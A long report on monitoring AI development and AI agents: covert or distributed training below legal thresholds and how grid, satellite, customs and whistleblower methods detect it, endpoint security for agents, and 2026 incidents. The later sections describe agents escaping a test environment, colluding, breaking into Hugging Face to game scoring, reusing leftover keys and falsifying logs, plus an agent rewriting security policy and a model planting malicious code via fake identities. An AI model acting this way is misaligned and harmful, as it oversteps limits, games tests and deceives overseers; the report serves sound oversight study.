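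In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of leading models such as Grok 4. Internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had been growing fivefold. At those rates, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, would have needed 100 days at its peak speed to do 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Slower growth over the past year supports this doubt. If internet runs had kept growing 20-fold a year after Covenant-72B appeared in March, one would have reached about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by now.

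The groups behind community training runs recruit in public and publish their models, so they are not really hiding, but a regulator would struggle to find somebody to hold responsible. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community runs, which have no central point of control, from a large company's use of several distant clusters. No single cloud provider could stop a community run by closing an account.

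A small group can also do more with an ordinary cluster and stay below every legal threshold in use. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) describes an open-source project with ten full-time staff that planned to train a model with 23 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens in three months. That is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B but a quarter of the EU's threshold. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the run uses 11 of Nvidia's 72-chip systems, or 792 chips. Marin publishes its code, data and training curves as it goes. A group that can afford such a cluster has little reason to train over the internet unless it needs to avoid a stricter rule.

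### Networks of small hidden sites

Such a rule might come from a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from MIRI, has some of the strictest published limits. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman simulated what it would cost a well-funded developer to exceed various thresholds within two years, using only sites below the registration limit and ordinary internet connections.

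| Threshold | Number of sites | Cost of hardware | Ordinary training run that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (proposed treaty) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The last column matters most for judging the danger. Small sites have little memory, which limits the size of the model, so the developer has to use the extra compute to train a small model for longer than is efficient. It would spend $3.8 billion on a model that an ordinary data centre could match with about a fifth of the compute. Breaking the 10²⁴ limit, by contrast, costs little and barely reduces the model's quality.

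The figures for thousands of sites are uncertain because Rahman checked the simulator against Covenant-72B, which had about 20 participants, and extrapolated. Rahman says the assumptions mostly err toward underestimating the efficiency of distributed training, and new techniques could lower the costs further. But the table covers only hardware, and a secret operation would also have to pay for electricity, buildings and staff.

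MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) tightens the institute's earlier proposal, so that owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. In the simulator, this rule nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and means the training needs five times as many sites.

More sites give an overseer more chances to find one. If each had a 5% chance of being discovered, the overseer would have a 10% chance of finding at least one site in a network of two, but an 83% chance in a network of 34. With 4,706 sites, finding at least one would be practically certain. But finding one site might not expose the rest. Rahman warns that a regulator may be unable to prove that a site belongs to a larger operation. MIRI hopes that inspections would turn up links to other sites, and that some of the technicians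 who maintain the sites would talk.

Electricity use is another way to find these sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 average American households. That practically rules out a private home. An ordinary business could draw as much power, but usually much less at night, whereas a training site runs around the clock. Parshall measures this with the load factor:

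load factor = average power ÷ peak power

A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, while a site that trains AI models constantly has a load factor close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. Inspectors could visit such a small group. A developer could make its site look more normal by training only half the time, but would need twice as many chips or twice as much time.

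Utilities already search for hidden loads of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at some 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering parts of its network with the amounts customers' meters recorded, and reduced the theft by more than 80%. A developer that paid for its power would not create that discrepancy, but its meter would show the constant load.

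The method is much weaker when the site shares a meter with a business that uses at least five times as much power, and Parshall does not expect to detect such a site directly. Inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios they would need roughly 30,000 visits a year, about as many as the US workplace-safety agency makes, for a 95% chance of finding at least one site in the network. The study also leaves out sites with their own power supply and assumes the government can obtain grid data for the whole country. Parshall tested part of the method on measurements from a university campus, but nobody has yet tried it on hidden AI chips.

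### Undeclared data centres

A state or large company could instead put all its chips in one secret data centre. This avoids the inefficiency of distributed training, but a single large site is much easier to find. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ways to find such sites, several of which work without the suspected country's cooperation.

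Satellite photographs can show construction, power lines and cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says a site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat through large cooling systems, and Parshall says satellites can readily detect sites of about 10 megawatts. Infrared images can help, because a data centre in constant use stays at nearly the same temperature day and night. But AI data centres are hard to tell from other data centres, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that in satellite images they may even be mistaken for other industrial buildings. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures, but they need permission or have to fly covertly.

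A site's visibility also depends on how quickly its owner wants to finish the run. Parshall calculates that 10²⁷ FLOP in two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to hide a load of that size. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over the same period would need about a tenth as much power, and satellites don't readily detect sites that small.

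Hiding the site underground or putting its waste heat into water would also make remote detection harder. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s is technically possible, but only under demanding conditions. Satellites would probably reveal its construction. The finished site would be much harder to find, though maintenance might reveal it. Mines and excavated caverns are easier to maintain than underwater sites. An ordinary industrial building is the easiest of these to set up unnoticed because its deliveries and staff look normal, so an overseer should probably worry more about such buildings than about underwater sites.

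Energy records can reveal a large load that no declared business explains. Wasil and colleagues also suggest using the energy delivered to a site to estimate its compute. They note that economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to check whether the growth figures were exaggerated. But the owner could disguise the load or put the data centre inside a power plant. A foreign inspector faces a bigger problem, because the suspected state may control the grid data. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a foreign government might have to obtain the data through espionage. Parshall's method suits a government searching its own territory.

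Customs records could show a country importing far more AI chips than its declared data centres need, and banks could flag unusually large purchases. Customs records would miss smuggled chips, older chips already in the country and chips made there, and shell companies could hide the payments. Still, both methods would work equally well wherever the chips were housed, including in a warehouse or a cave, because they track imports and purchases.

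Wasil and colleagues suggest encouraging whistleblowers with legal protection, secure ways to report and rewards. They point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million after their reports led to a $415 million settlement in 2016. An authoritarian state could deter its engineers from reporting or cut them off from inspectors. Wasil and colleagues propose regular interviews as a partial remedy, but these require the state's consent.

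They give no detection rate for any of these methods, but hope that each will cover gaps in the others. Four independent methods, each with a 50% chance of finding a site, would together find it 94% of the time. But these methods are not independent. An underground site with its own power plant would escape both satellite photographs and grid records, so the overseer would have to rely on chip records and people.

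Large companies may also spread training over publicly known sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Sites that large would be easy to find by satellite, but the overseer would need the company's records or the traffic between sites to know they were training the same model.

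### Small groups with open-weight models

Compute monitoring hardly reaches people who adapt an existing open-weight model, because fine-tuning uses only a tiny fraction of the compute that the original developer used to train it. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one chip from the earlier examples can do in under three and a half hours. Even MIRI's proposed treaty would ban fine-tuning only above 10²³ FLOP, about 20,000 times as much.

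None of the records available to an overseer would stand out. A cloud provider would see one chip rented for an afternoon, and someone who owned the chip would leave no rental record. Including cooling, the chip would draw about 1.6 kilowatts, slightly more than an average American household. By comparison, Parshall reports that Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts. Lowering the limits enough to catch this kind of work would mean monitoring ordinary computer owners, which Shavit deliberately avoided.

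Seferis and Fist say their own approach fails for open-weight models, because people can cheaply remove the safety training. They write that removing it should ideally cost about as much as training the model from scratch. Researchers have proposed safeguards that are harder to remove, but Seferis and Fist consider these unproven on frontier models. A compute threshold can still help, because a regulator could require the developer of a model as large as Llama 3 to test it before publishing the weights. After publication, the regulator would have to rely on other tools.

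### Which tools could reach whom

These are rough judgements based on the evidence above, since most of the methods have no measured detection rate.

| Actor | Cloud records | Grid data | Satellite and thermal images | Chip sales and customs records | Staff and whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer who splits a job | Good, if providers share reports | Little use, because the data centre is already known | Little use | Little use | Possible |
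| Community training over the internet | Only for rented chips | Little use for home computers | No | Partial | Hardly needed, because the run is public |
| Secret network of small sites | No, unless it rents chips | Good, unless the sites share a larger user's meter | No | Good, if there is a reliable registry | More likely with more sites |
| State or company with an undeclared data centre | No | Good at home, poor abroad | Good above about 10 megawatts | Good for legal imports | Possible, but weaker in a closed state |
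| Small group adapting an open-weight model | Hardly any | No | No | No | Rarely |

### Is it enough to catch the largest?

One argument for concentrating on the largest actors is that the most capable models come from a few companies, which are also the easiest to watch. AI Frontiers notes that most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of their computing jobs. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. If hidden projects stay well behind, governments and companies will have dealt with similar models under supervision, and had time to prepare, before those projects catch up. Seferis and Fist use the same reasoning to call a three-year delay safe.

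The objection is that a dangerous ability remains dangerous after the leading models surpass it. A model that could help somebody build a biological weapon, for example, could do so just as well three years later, when training it would take much less compute. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency mentioned earlier, a run the size of Covenant-72B could match one of today's 10²⁶ FLOP models in about three years. At the slower rate of just under a doubling each year, it would take about eight and a half. Internet runs may also grow, which would shorten both periods, but the efficiency lost to slow links would lengthen them.

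Catching only the largest actors is a reasonable aim if the main danger comes from whoever has the most capable AI, as in a race between companies or states. It is not enough if some AI abilities would be dangerous in anyone's hands. Epoch AI concludes that training models over the internet limits the range of models that regulation based on large data centres can cover. Lower registration thresholds would widen that range for a while but require more inspections, and they would not affect models whose weights are already public.

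## Watching AI software with endpoint and network security tools

Many organisations already keep records to catch intruders, and these can show an overseer how people use a model once its weights are public. The records cover only the machines that each organisation manages, and they belong to that organisation, so a regulator would usually have to ask for them.

### How endpoint detection works

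Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software works in four steps:

1. A sensor on the machine records each program that starts, which program started it, the files it opens or changes, and the connections it makes.
2. The software links these events into a process tree, which shows how each program led to the next.
3. It compares the events with rules for known attack methods and with patterns learned from earlier attacks. It may also check how common and trusted a file is.
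4. It responds. Depending on the rule, it may only log the event, alert an analyst, block the action, or isolate the machine by cutting nearly all its network connections.

If a coding agent runs a script that opens the file where a browser keeps its passwords, the sensor records that the agent started the script and that the script opened the file. A rule may block this because criminals steal passwords the same way. An analyst can trace the activity back through the process tree from the file to the agent.

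In CSO Online's *Runtime* (2026), CrowdStrike's Elia Zaitsev compares the sensor to a flight data recorder. Most default logs don't distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. CrowdStrike's sensor uses the process tree to establish what an agent did, according to VentureBeat (2026). Zaitsev told VentureBeat that the tree shows, for example, whether a web browser was opened by a person from the desktop or by an AI application. A company can therefore let employees do something while forbidding their agents to do it.

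The tree does not contain the user's instructions to the agent or the text the model wrote while deciding what to do. Endpoint tools also miss agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud. GitHub's cloud coding agent, for example, leaves no footprint on the user's laptop (Canale and Soulis, *Detecting Shadow AI*, 2026).

### Networks, accounts, inventories and decoys

A network filter checks the destination of each connection against lists of allowed and blocked addresses. It can stop an agent that relies on a cloud model by blocking its connection to that model. But the traffic is normally encrypted, and Canale and Soulis note that AI providers often share delivery networks with unrelated services, so the destination may be unclear. Zaitsev says a firewall shows only that something on the computer is contacting an AI model, whereas EDR can identify the program.

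Identity and access logs record which account signed in, what it opened and how its permissions changed. They are most useful when each agent has its own account. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, described an AI agent at a Fortune 50 company that lacked the permissions to fix a problem, so it rewrote the company's security policy to remove the restriction. VentureBeat reports that every identity check passed and that the company noticed the change by accident.

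An inventory lists the AI programs on each machine. CrowdStrike's sensors have detected more than 1,800 different AI applications on its customers' machines, with about 160 million instances. An inventory works well for commercial products, but it can miss an agent that a programmer writes in a few dozen lines of code, because there is no installer to detect. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of its own customers, which found that security teams knew about roughly a third of the AI in their organisations.

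A decoy is a fake server, file or password with no real use. Nobody has a legitimate reason to touch it, so any contact is suspicious and false alarms should be rare. Coding agents make false alarms more likely because they sometimes read stored passwords for harmless purposes. Trying to use a fake password is therefore more suspicious than opening the file that contains it. A capable agent might also recognise a decoy and avoid it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

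| Tool | What it can show about an AI agent | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| EDR | Programs started, files opened and connections made, and which agent was behind them | The user's instructions and the model's reasoning |
| Network filter | That a machine is contacting an AI service, when and how much | Usually the program responsible, the content, or a model running on the machine itself |
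| Identity and access logs | Which account opened what, and changes in permissions | Whether a person or an agent was using a shared account, or whether anyone wanted a permitted action |
| Inventory | Which known AI products are present | Many home-made agents, and what any agent has done |
| Decoy | That something touched a resource with no legitimate use | Anything about an agent that never touches it |

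### The precedent of cryptocurrency mining

Security teams have already had to find one kind of unwanted computing on their machines, cryptocurrency mining. Miners earn coins by repeating a calculation a huge number of times to validate transactions. This uses a lot of electricity, so criminals secretly mine on other people's computers.

Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) built a detector for this in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*. HPC stands for hardware performance counters, which count events inside a processor, such as failed attempts to find data in its fast memory. The researchers recorded 28 kinds of event ten times a second on two laptops. Each laptop mined 11 currencies and did 11 ordinary tasks, including video calls, 3D rendering and a game. The researchers made fifty 30-second recordings of each activity, for a total of 1,100 per laptop.

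Their classifier was a random forest, the method that Rahman and Tajdari later used to recognise AI training. It distinguished mining from the other tasks with 100% accuracy on one laptop and 99.9% on the other, and five seconds of readings gave nearly the same accuracy. It was also at least about 99.7% accurate on Bitcoin mining programs that were not in its training data, because every Bitcoin miner has to repeat the same calculation. But a profile recorded on one processor model did not work on another, so a company with many kinds of computer would need recordings from each.

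The test was easier than real use because the researchers ran one program at a time and half the recordings were of mining. A company that checked 10,000 laptops every hour and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the checks would get 240 false alarms a day.

A criminal can disguise cryptocurrency mining by slowing it down or adding other calculations, but either change reduces income. Gangwal and colleagues assume that the criminal wants as much profit as possible. This argument is stronger for mining than for disguised AI training, because a criminal gains nothing from mining that earns too little.

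Cloud providers have a similar problem when criminals take over a customer's account. Hackers did this to Tesla's Amazon account, according to a 2018 report that Gangwal and colleagues cite. Amazon's GuardDuty service flags rented machines that contact addresses linked to cryptocurrency mining. In 2022, Google introduced a detector that scans the memory of a customer's virtual machines for mining software. Customers turn on these services to protect themselves, so a provider would need different terms to use such tools to police its customers.

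The mining precedent suggests that an organisation may be able to detect someone training or running a model on its computers without permission, since these tasks, like mining, keep the hardware busy with repetitive arithmetic. The precedent is less helpful for finding a typical agent, because the agent's model usually runs in a provider's data centre. The user's laptop does little computing, and the agent's work there is a mixture of ordinary tasks. A company also probably wants many of its agents, whereas it can treat all secret mining as unwanted.

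### Harmless agents that look like attackers

*When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security company Sophos, examines how EDR responds to AI agents that companies want to use. Sophos looked at which of its rules were set off by AI coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, on Windows machines during seven days in June 2026. Some of the rules block an action, while silent rules only record it. Sophos sorted the hits mostly by the categories in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the US non-profit MITRE.

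| Category | What it covers | Share of blocking hits | Share of silent hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential access | Getting at stored passwords and sign-in data | 56.2% | Included in "other" |
| Execution | Running code in suspicious ways | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| "Disrupt" (Sophos's own category) | Running little-known programs while extra protection is active | 4.1% | Included in "other" |
| Evasion | Actions that can hide activity from defenders | Included in "other" | 38.5% |
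| Command and control | Connections like those attackers use to direct a machine | Included in "other" | 34.0% |
| Other | | 10.9% | 16.4% |

The shares are based on counts of machines, not individual events, as The Hacker News (2026) also notes. They include only machines on which an agent set off a rule, and Sophos does not say how many agents set off none, so the figures don't show how many agents misbehave. Credential access could make up 56.2% of blocking hits whether one agent in ten set off a rule or one in 10,000.

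Sophos does not consider the activity malicious in general. For example, a popular add-on that lets agents operate a web browser decrypted the browser's stored sign-in data, almost certainly for a harmless reason. Sophos also has a rule, more than five years old, that was meant to catch malicious scripts that disguise their text. Agents now format some of their scripts in a similar way, so Sophos has adjusted the rule to reduce false alarms.

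In another case, Codex tried to download Python from its official website. Sophos blocked the attempt because attackers often use the same method. Over the next ten minutes, Codex tried several variations and then switched to a different built-in tool, which Sophos also blocked. Changing methods after a block used to be a good sign of a human attacker, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

A company that blocks one method has to expect an agent to try others, even when nobody has told it to get around the rules. Security staff also learn less from a series of blocked attempts than they used to. Sophos could exempt known agents from more rules, but an attacker who took over one of those agents would get the same exemptions. Sophos plans to adjust some rules and keep others, because decrypting stored passwords is risky whoever does it.

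The records also don't reliably show whether an attacker used AI. In a separate report on AI security, Sophos (2026) says AI assistance leaves no visible trace in the records of many incidents.

### Are actions enough?

Zaitsev argues that EDR already provides the main defence against misbehaving agents. A model's reasoning is hard to inspect, and people and models can always use language to deceive. But an agent can cause damage only through actions, such as changing a file or contacting a server, which EDR can record or block. Zaitsev says in TechSpective's *The Agentic Threat Surface Already Has A Defense* (2026) that what matters is whether the company allows an agent to connect to an untrusted server, not whether the agent intends to.

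This is convincing when a company can decide in advance what agents may do. If no coding agent should open the payroll files, EDR can enforce that rule without anyone needing to know why an agent tried to open them. It is much less convincing when the same action may be right or wrong depending on what the user asked for.

SecurityInfoWatch's *7 Blind Spots AI Agents Create for Security Teams* objects that "EDR sees activity, not intent". Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Uber, give an example of this problem in *ADR*. A user asks an agent to summarise a support ticket, and the agent reads secret keys and sends a web request. Anyone who knows what the user asked for can see that something is wrong, but EDR records only the file access and the connection, both of which might be normal in another task.

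AI software can take unwanted actions even when no attacker is involved. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a case, first reported by ABC News in August 2026, in which an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. An endpoint tool on the user's machine would probably have recorded little more than a browser connecting to the gym's website.

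Most participants in this argument, including CrowdStrike, have a commercial interest in it. The SecurityInfoWatch article is by Brad LaPorte, chief marketing officer of Morphisec, which sells a rival approach. CrowdStrike's competitor Palo Alto Networks published a post titled *Your EDR is Blind to the Agentic Frontier*. Hanah-Marie Darley, whose company Geordie AI sells security for agents, says in *Rethinking Security* that EDR remains critical but was not built for AI agents.

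CrowdStrike's marketing also conflicts with Zaitsev's argument. Its page *AIDR*, which promotes a newer kind of product, says traditional security tools "were not built for this moment". The company also advertises a service in which its analysts "assess intent". All these vendors' claims need better evidence than their own product pages, and two 2026 studies provide some.

### Telling an agent from an ordinary program

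Canale and Soulis tested whether behaviour alone can identify an agent. They ran 12 simulated agents and nine harmless jobs on a Windows laptop, five times each. Three of the harmless jobs were "behavioural twins", which ran the same programs as three of the agents but connected to services unrelated to AI.

The study compared four detectors. One looked only for the names of known AI programs. Two looked for a program that had an encrypted web connection and also started a command shell (a program that carries out typed instructions). The fourth, the study's own open-source Agent Detector, combined behaviour with other evidence, especially whether the program was connected to a known AI service. The table counts what each detector flagged in at least three of the five runs.

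| Detector | Agents detected | Harmless jobs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 |
| Behaviour of common scripting programs | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 |
| Agent Detector | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. This follows from the design, because a detector that looks only at behaviour cannot distinguish an agent from its exact twin. Canale and Soulis accept that a better rule might use differences in timing or traffic volume, but they did not test this.

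Agent Detector is less reliable than its perfect score implies. Canale and Soulis had already corrected mistakes that earlier runs of the same tests revealed, and the tool scanned each agent within seconds of the agent starting. It detected two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. In a separate experiment with an agent that worked intermittently, it detected the agent in only 15 of 40 scans.

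The tool normally scans once an hour. If each scan has a 37.5% chance of finding such an agent, the eight scans in a working day have a 98% chance of finding it at least once. If the agent works for only an hour, the single scan will probably miss it. The tool also missed an agent that ran for just five seconds. EDR records events continuously, so it would not have this gap, but it would still have to recognise the program as an agent.

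Canale and Soulis did not test a commercial EDR product, and their test bench of nine harmless jobs cannot show how many false alarms a company would get. Their results fit part of Zaitsev's argument, since endpoint records that connect a program with a known AI service can identify many agents. But after finding an agent, its owner still needs to know whether it did what somebody asked.

### Adding the agent's own records

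Uber's system, which Li and colleagues call ADR, is meant to answer that second question by collecting what EDR leaves out. Once an hour, a small program reads the session files saved by coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code and reconstructs the user's instructions, the model's written reasoning and each tool call. An AI model screens every session, and a second model investigates the suspicious ones. The second model can look up the source code of the agent's tools, descriptions of known attacks, and company policy.

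Li and colleagues tested ADR on 302 tasks, of which 42 were attacks or violations of company policy. It detected 28 of the 42 (67%) and wrongly flagged none of the 260 harmless tasks. Three other detectors found 8 to 17 of the 42 and wrongly flagged 30 to 40 harmless tasks. ADR found only one of the five cases in which an agent abused its permissions. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but identity checks also tend to miss this kind of misuse.

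Sending every task straight to the second model raised the detection rate to 80.5%, but also caused two false alarms and increased cost by 29%. Uber preferred fewer false alarms because people have to investigate them.

False alarms were much more common in real use. Uber ran ADR for over ten months, and it eventually covered more than 7,200 computers and 10,000 sessions a day. Of the alerts that reached human analysts, 34% were real problems and 49% were false alarms. The remaining 17% were correct but harmless, mostly because Uber's security staff were testing its defences. Many false alarms came from long, complex sessions, such as those in which an agent analysed a large body of code.

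Zaitsev told TechSpective that security companies used to consider a rule with a 50% false-positive rate too noisy to release. Zaitsev expects such rules to become practical as AI takes over the first review of alerts. However, about half of Uber's alerts were false even after AI models had reviewed the sessions.

The most common real problem was that passwords and other credentials were exposed outside the company, often before ADR raised an alert. Uber therefore added a simpler check that examines each prompt before the agent's software sends it to the model, and blocks any that seem to contain a credential. Of 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were real. The check looks for known text patterns, so it doesn't have to judge intent, but it can't recognise attacks that depend on context.

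A system like ADR also depends on the records agents keep. Some agents keep none, and coding agents can overwrite a session's log when somebody replays the session, according to CSO Online. Others produce too much to read. An employee typically generates 50 to 100 log entries in two hours, while an agent can generate 10 to 20 times as many. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what led to an action. EDR is useful because its sensor makes a separate record of what happened, which an analyst can compare with the agent's account.

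### What public agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the joint guidance, which is less partisan than the vendors' claims. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced it on 1 May. The agencies want AI security to be part of ordinary cyber security instead of a separate discipline, which supports Zaitsev's case for extending existing tools.

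But they also want organisations to monitor prompts, tool use and internal reasoning as well as actions. Organisations should flag differences between what an agent said it would do and what it did, and use several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

Other recommendations would make the logs easier to trust. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity and an entry in a register, and systems should refuse access to unregistered agents. Agents should not be able to write to the logs, and deleting logs should require a person's approval.

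An attack can be hard to spot even in accurate logs. The agencies describe a fictional company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's permissions. The logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions, which delays detection. Narrower permissions would limit the damage even if nobody noticed the attack.

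The guidance includes no tests or detection rates, and the agencies acknowledge gaps in the available tools. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires the country's government agencies to continuously monitor each agent and how it interacts with its environment.

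## How far these tools can hold capable AI software

An alert is useful only if somebody reads it, works out what it means and has the authority to act on it. In 2026, AI agents attacked real computer systems several times, and the organisations running them were often slow to notice or act.

### What a stop can reach

A defender's options range from blocking a single action by an agent to shutting down every copy of the model that its developer runs. Narrower stops disrupt less but leave the agent more ways to continue.

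| What the defender stops | Who can usually do it | What may carry on | What else it interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action or program | Security software, automatically | The agent, which may try another way | Little, unless the alarm was false |
| One machine | The organisation's security team | Copies of the agent on other machines | All other work on that machine |
| An account or password | Whoever issued it | Agents with other accounts | Every program that shares the account |
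| A network connection | The network's owner | Work that needs no outside connection | Ordinary downloads and services |
| A cluster | Its owner or the cloud provider | Copies on other clusters | Every other job there |
| A model, wherever its developer runs it | The developer, perhaps on a government's order | Copies of the weights that others hold | Every customer and product that depends on it |

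The narrowest stops need no human decision. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a classifier that monitors its models during tests. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Governments have less experience with the widest stops. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models by imposing export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill introduced in the House that July, would require large AI companies to be able to stop inference, cut off particular users and shut a model down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could directly order them to do so after a serious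 incident. A company could appeal, but would have to obey in the meantime or pay up to $20 million a day.

The bill would also require officials writing the rules to consider the risk that stopping a model poses to critical infrastructure, and to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model down or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

However, the power would apply only to companies that offer their model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and it would not cover incidents during "structured testing". The most serious known incident of 2026 began in a test and mainly involved a model that its developer never released, so the developer might argue that the order could not apply. But the bill's definition of one kind of testing requires a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs.

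### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. The test measured how well the agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards against hacking to see the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study by staff of METR and the research group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents made contact with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly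 to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI's security tools detected trouble early. On 26 June, agents took control of an internal service that supplied them with software packages. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to the hacking test, and the people on call decided they did not need to stop it. They probably found it easy to dismiss because the agents' task was to hack.

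The service crashed on 4 July under the agents' heavy use. Staff investigated, found that agents had taken it over, and took it offline on 5 July. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. A day later, agents reached the internet through a weakness that nobody had known about. They entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, ran their own code there and downloaded four private code repositories.

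Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the AI system it uses to sort through its security records connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two days after they got in. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

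On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face published its disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI received another alert, about unusual account activity. By the next day, 23 days after the first alert, it had found evidence that its own agents might be responsible and had stopped the test.

### Why the stop took so long

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time by ending their runs, because the agents ran on computers it controlled and could not keep working once their runs ended. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face fell sharply by the morning of 12 July. By then, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified. The attack had also produced little that helped with cheating.

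OpenAI did not have a quick way to stop everything at once. On 20 July, responders blocked the test, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and initially cut off outside network access for every job in that research environment. By 23 July, they had reported shutting down all work with the models in the same family. They stopped all training and inference of the main model on 25 July and shut down one more version, which they had since found, on 29 July. OpenAI is now building tools to stop tests by type of job, agent or task.

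Stopping a run does not undo what the agent has done. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The defender therefore has to find and revoke such keys as well as stop the runs.

This model was also comparatively easy to stop, because only a few OpenAI employees used it, for research, and no customer relied on it. Shutting down a model that millions of people use would be a much harder decision, especially if the only evidence were one ambiguous alert.

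The incident also raises doubts about the records investigators rely on. Wijk and colleagues found that agents falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the falsifications they saw were small experiments, but they could not rule out more skillful ones they had missed. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately see. The case supports the public agencies' advice to check agents' reports against independent system logs.

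Security companies have argued that existing products could have caught the attack. Elastic, one of these companies, matched its detection rules to the stages of the break-in and says they already cover these kinds of behaviour. The claim is plausible, but Elastic worked from a published account, so it did not test whether its customers would have noticed the attack in time.

### An hour in one case, two months in another

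The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident the same month. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and deliberately gave them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

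The behaviour began on 25 July and went unnoticed until 28 July, when AISI's general network monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test while it ran, and is now adding some.

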